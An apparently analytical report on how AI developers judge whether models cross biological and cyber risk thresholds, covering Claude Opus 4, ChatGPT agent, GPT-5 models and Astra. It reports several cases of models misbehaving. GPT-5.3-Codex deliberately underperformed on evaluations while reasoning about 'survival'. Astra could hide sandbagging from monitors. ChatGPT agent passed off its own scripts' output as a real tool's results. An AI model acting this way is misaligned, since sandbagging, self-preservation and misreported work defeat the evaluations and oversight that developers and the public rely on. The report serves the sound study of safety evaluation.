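This arrangement gives doubtful results their own category and response, so Google can begin preparing without claiming more than it knows. But Google still has to make the hard judgment of whether a model that has passed the alert threshold has reached the critical level.

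### The phrases side by side

The last column partly rests on inference, because the frameworks have more to offer on making these findings than on undoing them.

| Phrase | Developer | What the developer must show | What follows | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficiently below" | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Strong evidence that the model lacks the skills, with a margin | ASL-2 safeguards stay | Yes, at the next full assessment |
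| "Act as though" surpassed | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Nothing; the rule applies when the showing fails | ASL-3 safeguards, and a check on the next level | Yes, if a later showing succeeds |
| "Falls short" | Anthropic, version 3.4 | That it does not believe the model has crossed, with reasons | Existing plans continue | Yes, in a later report |
| Threshold met | Anthropic, version 3.4 | A determination, which for AI research may rest on expectations | The company's plan for that threshold | The policy has no set procedure |
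| Not High | OpenAI, 2025 | Scores under the indicative thresholds, or the panel's judgment | No High safeguards | Yes, after new tests |
| "Treated as" High | OpenAI, 2025 | No definitive evidence | High safeguards | Yes; there is no finding to overturn |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical | OpenAI, on Astra | Only that doubt remains | More testing | Yes; OpenAI later found Astra to be Critical |
| Alert reached | Google DeepMind, 2025 | A result at the early-warning line | Closer assessment and faster work on safeguards | Later tests can settle the level either way |

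### One borderline result under four rules

A hypothetical case shows how the three phrases differ. A model scores 63% on a biology test, with a 95% interval from 57% to 69%. Its developer had decided in advance that a score of 60% would be cause for concern. In a small trial, novices do 1.3 times as well with the model as without it, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 2.1. Six of ten experts think the model is below the capability threshold, and none of them is sure. The safeguards for that threshold are not yet ready.

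Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have to add the safeguards because it has no strong evidence that the model lacks the skills, only six hesitant votes out of ten. Until the safeguards were ready, it would have to hold the model back or find equivalent measures. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could agree with the six, publish "not reached, with some uncertainty", and explain why. It could also give more weight to the other four and do more than the policy requires.

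At OpenAI, the score would exceed the indicative threshold, and the trial could serve as the deep dive. Under the 2025 framework, the panel could then recommend finding the model High, finding it not High, or treating it as High. At Google DeepMind, the model would have reached the alert threshold if that threshold were 60%. Google could report the alert, conclude that the model was still short of the critical level, and start preparing safeguards.

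If the score were lower, at 52% with an interval from 46% to 58%, and there were no trial, OpenAI's panel could stop there, Google would have no alert to report, and Anthropic under version 3.4 would probably write "not reached" with little hesitation. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would still have to make the rest of its case, including the forecast. If staff expected better prompting and tools to add ten points before the next round of tests, they would have trouble arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. Without that argument, the stricter safeguards would apply.

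## Why did Anthropic apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without finding that they were required?

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model, under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards and Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Opus 4 was the first model to run under ASL-3, although Anthropic had not found that it needed to. The relevant threshold then covered helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nearly all of Anthropic's own tests for it concerned biology.

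When in doubt, Anthropic treats a model as over the threshold, but that rule only partly explains the decision. The company had already planned on ASL-3 before it knew whether the model would need it.

### Preparing before the results

Three months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 after concluding that it was far enough below the threshold. But that model had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected a model to approach or cross the threshold soon. It decided to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model, whether or not it had established by then that the model needed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it wanted to start early because it expected to have to rework them.

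Anthropic had already built the safeguards, which made it easier to be cautious when the results came in. A company without them would have had to delay the release, find a substitute, or persuade itself that the model was safely below the threshold.

Anthropic staff tested versions of Opus 4 from several points in its training, including some without safety training. Some versions did best in biology and others in hacking or independent work, so Anthropic took the conservative step of giving its decision-makers every version's scores. One internal team wrote up the findings and another criticised them before Anthropic decided.

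For both models, Anthropic mostly ran what it calls rule-out evaluations, which can show that a model is below the threshold but not that it has crossed it. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold takes a rule-in evaluation, which is harder to carry out and usually needs human participants. If Opus 4 did well on the rule-out tests, Anthropic was therefore likely to end up unable to show that the model was below the threshold, rather than finding that it had crossed it.

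### The planning trial

Anthropic came closest to measuring uplift directly in a trial that gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

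The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift was therefore 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Under Anthropic's analysis, an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and 2.8 times or less was acceptable. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 line, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still judged the result "sufficiently close" to the line that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

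That was a reasonable reading of such a small trial. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 points on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. If those are 95% intervals, the true ratio could be anywhere from roughly 1.5 to 5. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have been 3.15 times the control score, which is above the acceptable level.

The measured uplift also depended on the grading. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a commentary from the time of that release, gives the uplift from Sonnet 3.7 as about 2.1 times. Under Deloitte's updated rubric it was 1.53 times, more than a quarter lower. That difference is larger than the margin by which Opus 4 fell below the 2.8 threshold, which was about a tenth.

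No model could have reached the upper line, because five times a control score of 25% is 125%, as *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, points out. Anthropic had an alternative upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 points over the control group, it was also unreachable. In a reply included in the commentary, Anthropic's side concedes that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and adds that the company measures uplift in several ways. With a control group this strong, the trial could have supported a finding that Opus 4 was acceptable but could hardly have shown that it was over the upper line.

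The trial also didn't directly test the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which compares what attackers with funding and up to a year could achieve with full access to the model and with only the online resources of 2023. The trial involved two days of writing, which leaves out the materials, practical skill and persistence a real attempt would need. Anthropic acknowledged this but kept a similar uplift cutoff to be conservative. Still, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

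### Tests that disagreed

Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity also spent three days questioning the models, both with and without safety training. They had no pass mark and were asked to judge whether releasing a model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, and that Sonnet 4 showed some improvement, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

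The other tests pointed in both directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score, 22.1% | Above | Above |
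| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Near it on three |
| Evading DNA-order screening | A usable design that also escapes screening | None | None |

The virology tasks gave the strongest evidence that Opus 4 might need stricter safeguards. The model had to use software tools in a long process of designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. On one task, its best result in five attempts was above Anthropic's threshold for ruling a model in. Most of the improvement came from the design work. Oddly, the finished models, which had safety training, did better on that task than versions from which Anthropic had removed it, even though those versions are meant to show a model's full capability.

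The knowledge questions were the best evidence in the model's favour. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far fewer than 27. But people had graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. On the laboratory questions, Opus 4 was well below human level at interpreting figures, although it had no search or biology tools. In the screening test, models could produce a design that assembled properly or one that got past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, but never one that did both. In August, Anthropic corrected two component scores it had misreported for this test. Anthropic learned little from the virology questions with images, because Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts on them.

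Anthropic did not use a formula to combine these results. Soon after the release, Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. The published results support the claim that Anthropic could not rule out the capability. Claude Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on a demanding task, came close to the limit in a small human trial and worried experienced testers, so it is hard to describe as safely below the threshold, even though it did poorly on other tests. But the results would not have supported a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, because both the participants and the testers reported critical errors.

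### Why the same tests cleared Sonnet 4

Anthropic determined that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. The model gave people less help than Opus 4 in the planning trial, and the expert testers found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed. In the activation report, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern.

That is stronger than the results justify. On both virology tasks Sonnet 4 scored above 50%, in the middle zone where Anthropic's own rule calls for additional evaluation. Anthropic noted only that the model was below the rule-in line, but a model below that line has not necessarily been ruled out. The planning trial is also inconclusive. On the same reading of the margins, the ratio for Sonnet 4 could be anywhere from about 1 to a little over 3, which includes values above the acceptable level. The participants also used an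 early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further analysis but did not expect it to change the determination.

The case for clearing Sonnet 4 therefore depended a good deal on its resemblance to Sonnet 3.7. That resemblance is useful evidence if Sonnet 3.7 was well below the threshold. But if each model only has to resemble the last one, a developer's models could cross a threshold through a series of small gains without any single release looking alarming. Anthropic raised this concern about one of its tests for the next level, calling it a "frog-boiling effect".

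### Ruling out the next level

Anthropic also had to check that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up. The ASL-4 threshold concerned state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A model would reach it if it could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists perform roughly as well as a world-class, state-backed weapons team. This requires much more capability than helping a novice, so Opus 4 could be near the ASL-3 threshold but far from the ASL-4 threshold.

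Anthropic again compared the model with Sonnet 3.7. On questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, Opus 4 averaged 45% and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41%, a difference well within the margin of error. The test had no clear pass mark, and the organisation that wrote it expected human experts to score about 10%. When Opus 4 had 30 attempts at each question, its best answers scored 81%, but Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right.

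Every model scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. On the other two, a substantial number of outputs exceeded it, though Anthropic found that models could do well on some tasks by finding or recalling published answers. A biosecurity expert then spent two days trying to get help designing new threats. The expert found some uplift in at least one place but judged Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safety training.

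Opus 4 had improved most on long tasks that a novice would otherwise struggle to complete, and much less on original work that might help an expert. This explains how Anthropic could rule out ASL-4 but not ASL-3. The two conclusions were not equally well supported, however. The ASL-4 tests were mostly weak proxies, Anthropic called its work on that level preliminary, and its confidence came largely from how high the ASL-4 threshold was.

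### What ASL-3 changed

The most visible change was the real-time classifiers, separate language models that read both users' requests and Claude's answers. To train them, Anthropic defined which uses were prohibited, which were legitimate but close to dangerous ones, and which were harmless, then generated artificial conversations of each type. Anthropic also used slower monitoring as a further check and paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences. It aimed to fix these within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with legitimate research could apply for exemptions.

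In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% of clearly prohibited requests without the new safeguards and 98.76% with them. A small change was to be expected, because the requests covered every kind of misuse and the new safeguards applied to only one. When Anthropic reran the biology requests, the safeguards blocked all the harmful answers. However, these requests were simple, and Anthropic reported that determined testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which it had since addressed.

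For security, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. A large model's weights are large files, so limiting the transfer speed makes them take longer to steal. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a hypothetical one-terabyte file would take more than a day to copy, which gives security staff time to notice and cut the connection. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary. It also required a second person to approve each employee's access to the weights, and allowed only approved software to run on company devices.

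The safeguards had substantial limits. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic thought biology accounted for most of the risk. Attacks that outsiders publicised around the launch had obtained help with chemical weapons, so they did not test the new classifiers. Anthropic also did not try to stop people extracting single, widely available facts, such as the formula for sarin, because its concern was sustained help through a long process. Its security standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted the company. By the time of the release, it also did not cover theft by some of the company's employees.

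### The changes to the policy

Anthropic had removed those employees from the threats covered by the standard on May 14, eight days before the release, in a revision it described as minor. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the model's weights or could request temporary access.

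Critics outside the company disagreed. The policy did not define a system that processes weights, and outsiders' guesses at the number of people excluded ranged from under a hundred to a few thousand, depending on how they read it. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so critics also doubted that a company could be well protected against organised crime if it was not protected against its own staff. They suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one. If staff had concluded before the change that they could not rule out ASL-3, the company might briefly have been in breach of its own policy.

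Anthropic argued that protection against these insiders was not warranted because the threat behind this threshold involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. The argument has some merit, since one employee's theft does not by itself give thousands of people access. But it depends on the thief keeping the model fairly private. Stolen weights can spread, and Anthropic wrote in its activation report that theft would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" at the centre of its concerns.

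Whether Anthropic breached its policy is harder to assess. It may have had temporary measures that met the old standard, or made its determination after the change. No public evidence shows that it broke the policy. But Anthropic did not explain why it changed the standard a week before a release that depended on it, and outsiders could not have checked whether the company had met the old version.

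Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article published on the day of the release, concerns a different promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", including the tests that would warn of it, but it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publishing those tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments at will, since the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to hold it accountable. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

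Both sides had a point. Anthropic had recorded the decision to drop the promise in the change log of its March 2025 policy, seven weeks before the release, and explained that preparing tests one level ahead "would add unnecessary complexity". That version also added the threshold for state weapons programmes, which Anthropic used to assess Opus 4. So the company did not hide the change, although a reader of the main web page would have missed it. But the original promise was meant to ensure that the next set of tests existed before anyone needed them. When Anthropic ruled out ASL-4, some of its tests had no agreed pass mark, and its policy still did not specify the ASL-4 safeguards.

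### A determination that never came

Anthropic described its use of ASL-3 as provisional. It said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and consider removing or adjusting the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic does not appear to have ever published an answer on whether Opus 4 required the stricter safeguards. In August 2025 it released a slightly improved version, Claude Opus 4.1, again under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure". According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the new model was not different enough to require a full assessment, so the company ran only automated tests, with no human trial and no expert testers. Opus 4.1 scored 86% on one virology task and 67% on the other, close to Opus 4's 84% and 72%, which left the question unresolved.

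As of late May 2026, Anthropic's public record of its policy decisions contained no final determination for Opus 4. In a later account of the episode, Anthropic still writes that it "could no longer confidently rule out" the capability. It may have reached a conclusion internally without announcing it.

Anthropic had little reason to finish determining whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Confirming that the model had crossed it would have left the same safeguards in place. Showing that the model was below it would have taken larger trials and more expert time, and would have let Anthropic relax the safeguards on a model it was already replacing with stronger ones. The safeguards had also become part of how the company operated. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's explanation of the 2026 rewrite, counts the better classifiers the company built to meet ASL-3 among the old policy's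 successes. GovAI notes that the rewritten policy commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

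## Why did OpenAI classify models as higher risk without definitive evidence?

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the first model it had put in that category. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had made a similar decision when it released Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

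OpenAI's previous models were "already on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. OpenAI classified the agent as High because it believed that several recent gains, each of which might look minor alone, could together take a model across the threshold.

Suppose a hypothetical threshold is set at 50 on a scale of biological ability, and three successive models score 46, 48 and 49, each with a margin of error of 5 points either way. If the developer only compares each model with the previous one, it will see no improvement larger than the error, even though any of the three could already be above 50. OpenAI avoided this mistake by considering how close its model was to the threshold rather than how much it had improved.

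But the same argument would apply to the first of the three models as well as the last. In April 2025, OpenAI had released its o3 reasoning model without treating it as High, even though it said at the time that its models were on the cusp of that level.

### What the biology tests found

OpenAI ran many of the tests on a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, which it had trained not to refuse requests. The results were mixed.

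| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 virology questions with images | Average score 40% | Above | No gain over earlier models |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Below both | Higher; the best of any model tested |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two | o3 was also between the two |
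| 15 hard virology questions | At least one expert had answered each | Failed | o3 usually failed too |
| 10 hard biology questions that needed a literature search | None given | 4 right | o3 averaged 1.5 |
| Ratings by seven experts | None | About 7.7 out of 10 for success on tasks | No matching score given |

Some of the human comparisons were uncertain. OpenAI originally reported that o3 scored 43% on the protocol questions, one point above the median expert, but lowered that score after removing more cases in which the model might have found the answers online. For the 350 virology questions, OpenAI used a human average of 40% in July 2025, but by February 2026 it used a median of 22.1% among experts in the field.

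The two sets of hard questions came from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Eight of its staff tried the product and found it roughly as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. This advantage was clearest on the literature questions, although there were only ten of them. A model with a 15% chance of answering each one correctly, o3's average, would get four or more right about 5% of the time by luck. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a model of equal ability that made different mistakes would probably have scored higher than o3 on them.

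ChatGPT agent did worse than o3 on two other SecureBio tests, apparently because the product changed during testing. The agent stopped running long series of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, so those scores are weak evidence of what the model could do when it was working normally.

SecureBio also gave ChatGPT agent longer tasks. The agent got a perfect score for designing DNA fragments in nearly every run. It also partly completed a task about obtaining a pathogen, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. In another task, it could not install a protein-design tool, so it wrote its own scripts and presented their output as results from the real tool, a substitution that a novice might not notice.

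The seven experts, whom OpenAI invited separately, each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version. They found it about as good as a specialist at answering knowledge questions. It was less reliable at carrying out tasks with software, partly because of technical faults. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience.

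OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, and the experts were less definite about them. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. But they also saw a real threat from a novice who had resources and was willing to persist. Their views support taking a precaution more than concluding that the model had reached High.

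### Was ChatGPT agent different enough from o3?

The fixed tests do not put ChatGPT agent and o3 on different sides of the threshold. ChatGPT agent did no better than o3 on the virology questions, and both models' tacit knowledge scores fell between the same two expert scores.

The best evidence that ChatGPT agent differs from earlier models is its ability to do research. Two virologists from SecureBio spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from it. They found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single request. This could matter for a novice, who may not know which questions to ask or in what order. Still, the evidence is mostly a few people's impressions, and nobody measured whether novices did better with ChatGPT agent than with o3.

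OpenAI did not claim a large difference between o3 and ChatGPT agent. Its argument requires only that o3 was close to the threshold and that ChatGPT agent was slightly closer. That justifies caution about ChatGPT agent, but it does not explain why OpenAI became cautious in July rather than April.

The state of OpenAI's safeguards may partly explain its decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that in June 2025 the company described how it was strengthening its biology safeguards as its models approached High. As at Anthropic, having safeguards already under way would have made it easier to be cautious. However, OpenAI did not give this as a reason, and the gain in research ability may have been enough by itself.

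### Stein-Perlman's criticism

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, had already criticised OpenAI for publishing its results and its conclusion about o3 without explaining how it got from one to the other. OpenAI reported results on four sets of biology questions. It described the first as close to saturated, and by Stein-Perlman's reading o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on the other three. He thought these results suggested that o3 had dangerous capabilities, and certainly did not rule them out. OpenAI had not explained what results would have changed its mind.

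Whether o3 matched the experts depends partly on the expert score used for comparison. On tacit knowledge, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the expert consensus. On the protocol questions, it scored below the median expert after OpenAI's correction. The results are therefore less alarming than Stein-Perlman described, but they don't answer his objection, because OpenAI had not explained which expert score mattered or why.

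A week after the release of ChatGPT agent, he agreed in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025) that the model might give novices meaningful help. But he thought the same was true of o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions matched to their specialties. In his view, OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not provide meaningful uplift.

One commenter on the earlier post partly defended the companies, arguing that a high score on tests of this kind may mean little in practice because they don't require a model to remember what happened over a long project or to learn as it works. The commenter therefore thought companies were right to set demanding thresholds. This is a fair reason to doubt that o3 had reached High. The laboratory trial described earlier, which used models from around the same time, also found no significant benefit to novices on its main measure. But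 if knowledge tests are such poor evidence, they can't show that a model is safe either, so a company that relies on this argument needs other evidence for its conclusion.

Nobody replied for OpenAI in the discussion where Stein-Perlman asked why it had not been cautious sooner. The OpenAI staff who defended the ChatGPT agent decision were answering people who thought it too cautious. *GPT Agent is standing by*, a commentary on the release, quotes the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak responding to the view that biological risk is not real and that models only provide information people could find by searching.

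Stein-Perlman thought the decision changed what outsiders should examine. For the first time, OpenAI was arguing that a system was safe because of its safeguards, not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. According to his summary of OpenAI's tests, safety training prevented harmful answers to 88% of the inputs in one set and 97% in another, and a separate monitor caught 84% in a third. Outside testers found further weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed. He doubted that banning accounts would do much, because people can open new ones, and he could not tell whether OpenAI claimed to have met its own standard for protecting the model's weights. Even so, he rated OpenAI's work about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's.

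### GPT-5 and the missing caveat

Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats that the company had no definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach. SecureBio found that the new model performed about as well as o3 in biology.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
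| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | No score |

SecureBio's other tests had similar results. The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking was a little weaker than o3 on two longer tasks, a little stronger on one and almost identical on another. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by one percentage point on a new set of troubleshooting questions, while o3 remained the best model on tacit knowledge.

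OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High although it was about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High four months earlier. The precaution had become the default for the company's leading models. The different treatment makes sense if OpenAI had come to think that o3 was too close to the threshold, but in that case its earlier decision looks too permissive. OpenAI did not publish a new determination for o3.

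By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped adding the caveat that definitive evidence was missing for biology, though it still did so for hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) kept the weaker wording that OpenAI was "treating" this coding model as High in biology, as it had done for others in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the evidence in biology had become definitive, and GPT-5.3-Codex still scored below the median expert on the 108 protocol questions.

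Some staff had left the caveat out from the start. In July 2025, Barak described ChatGPT agent as the first model OpenAI had "classified" as High for biological risk. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, used the same word in a post that VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* quotes. Readers could easily take "classified" to mean that OpenAI had found the model had reached that level.

Low scores had also become harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they cannot make the model look less capable, but this does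 not correct for deliberately wrong answers.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and three tests for hacking

OpenAI first took a precautionary approach to cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. It could do that by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in real operations.

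OpenAI had been expecting a model to reach High capability in cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, called that model "very capable" at cybersecurity but not High, and predicted that rapid progress would continue. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* also rated the next coding model very capable but not High.

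OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully for GPT-5.3-Codex than it had for ChatGPT agent. It studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It then chose one test for each skill and set a pass mark, which it called a canary threshold. Passing all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so the tests, like most of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, could only rule the level out.

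GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. The tests did not all show a large improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex:

- On professional-level hacking challenges, the two models did equally well.
- On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI used this test to measure consistency.
- In a set of simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attacks at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.2-Codex had completed 8.

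OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If the CVE-Bench score settled whether the newer model was consistent enough, the difference was tiny. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, so three percentage points is about three more successes in 102 attempts. The results from the simulated networks are much stronger evidence that the newer model was more capable. In one network, it worked out unaided that a server was running a modified program, found a copy of the program, analysed it and broke into the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

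These tests still could not show that the model had reached High. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and they were less cluttered than real networks, which made it easier to find a route through them. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also got mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 86% of the company's network attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it did no better at finding and exploiting flaws. It also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage operations.

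OpenAI's conclusion that it could not rule out High follows directly from how it set up the tests. Its explanation also answers part of Stein-Perlman's criticism. In 2025, he pointed out that an earlier OpenAI system scored 70% on professional hacking challenges and that OpenAI had not explained what score would indicate danger. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained which tests counted, why it chose them, and what passing them did and did not establish.

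OpenAI also later described these models in firmer terms. In March 2026, it applied its High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By August, it described its previous models, up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at" High. On September 1, though, it again called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model it had "treated as" High.

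### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI decided that Astra met it.

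A model can reach Critical in two ways. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. Both are much more demanding than High, and a developer could in principle demonstrate either by having the model do it.

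Standard benchmarks were inconclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and also found and used two unreported flaws.

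The most direct evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra first targeted a widely used browser. After 29 hours, it had an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a well-defended operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and use one to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

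OpenAI staff could watch Astra break into the software, which demonstrated most of what the first definition of Critical describes. They never had such a demonstration in biology for ChatGPT agent, so they had to infer from test questions what a novice might achieve.

Irregular's tests also showed a large improvement, with one important exception.

| Irregular's test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
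| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| The seven hardest of those challenges | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser result, unless the two organisations meant different things by "hardened" or gave the model different amounts of time and computing power.

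OpenAI's definition also requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the system card describes only a browser and an operating system in detail. Astra also had a little human help, because the experts noticed that the first browser was missing some protections. For a safety threshold, it seems too strict to conclude from these gaps that OpenAI still could not rule out Critical but had not shown it. Astra had defeated two very different kinds of well-defended software within days, and waiting for a long list of such cases would mean letting the model attack more real products before accepting the result. OpenAI did leave some room for doubt by writing that it "now believes" Astra meets the threshold.

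In biology, Astra remained below Critical. OpenAI relied mainly on four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. It had used one of them before, and the other three were new and draw on unpublished data. Astra scored below the provisional pass mark on each test. On the one about how changes to a human protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60. OpenAI says the marks for most of these tests were difficult to set, and it expects to change them. It also found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI reports no sign of this in the biology tests, but the finding makes low scores somewhat less reassuring.

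### What each decision did to access

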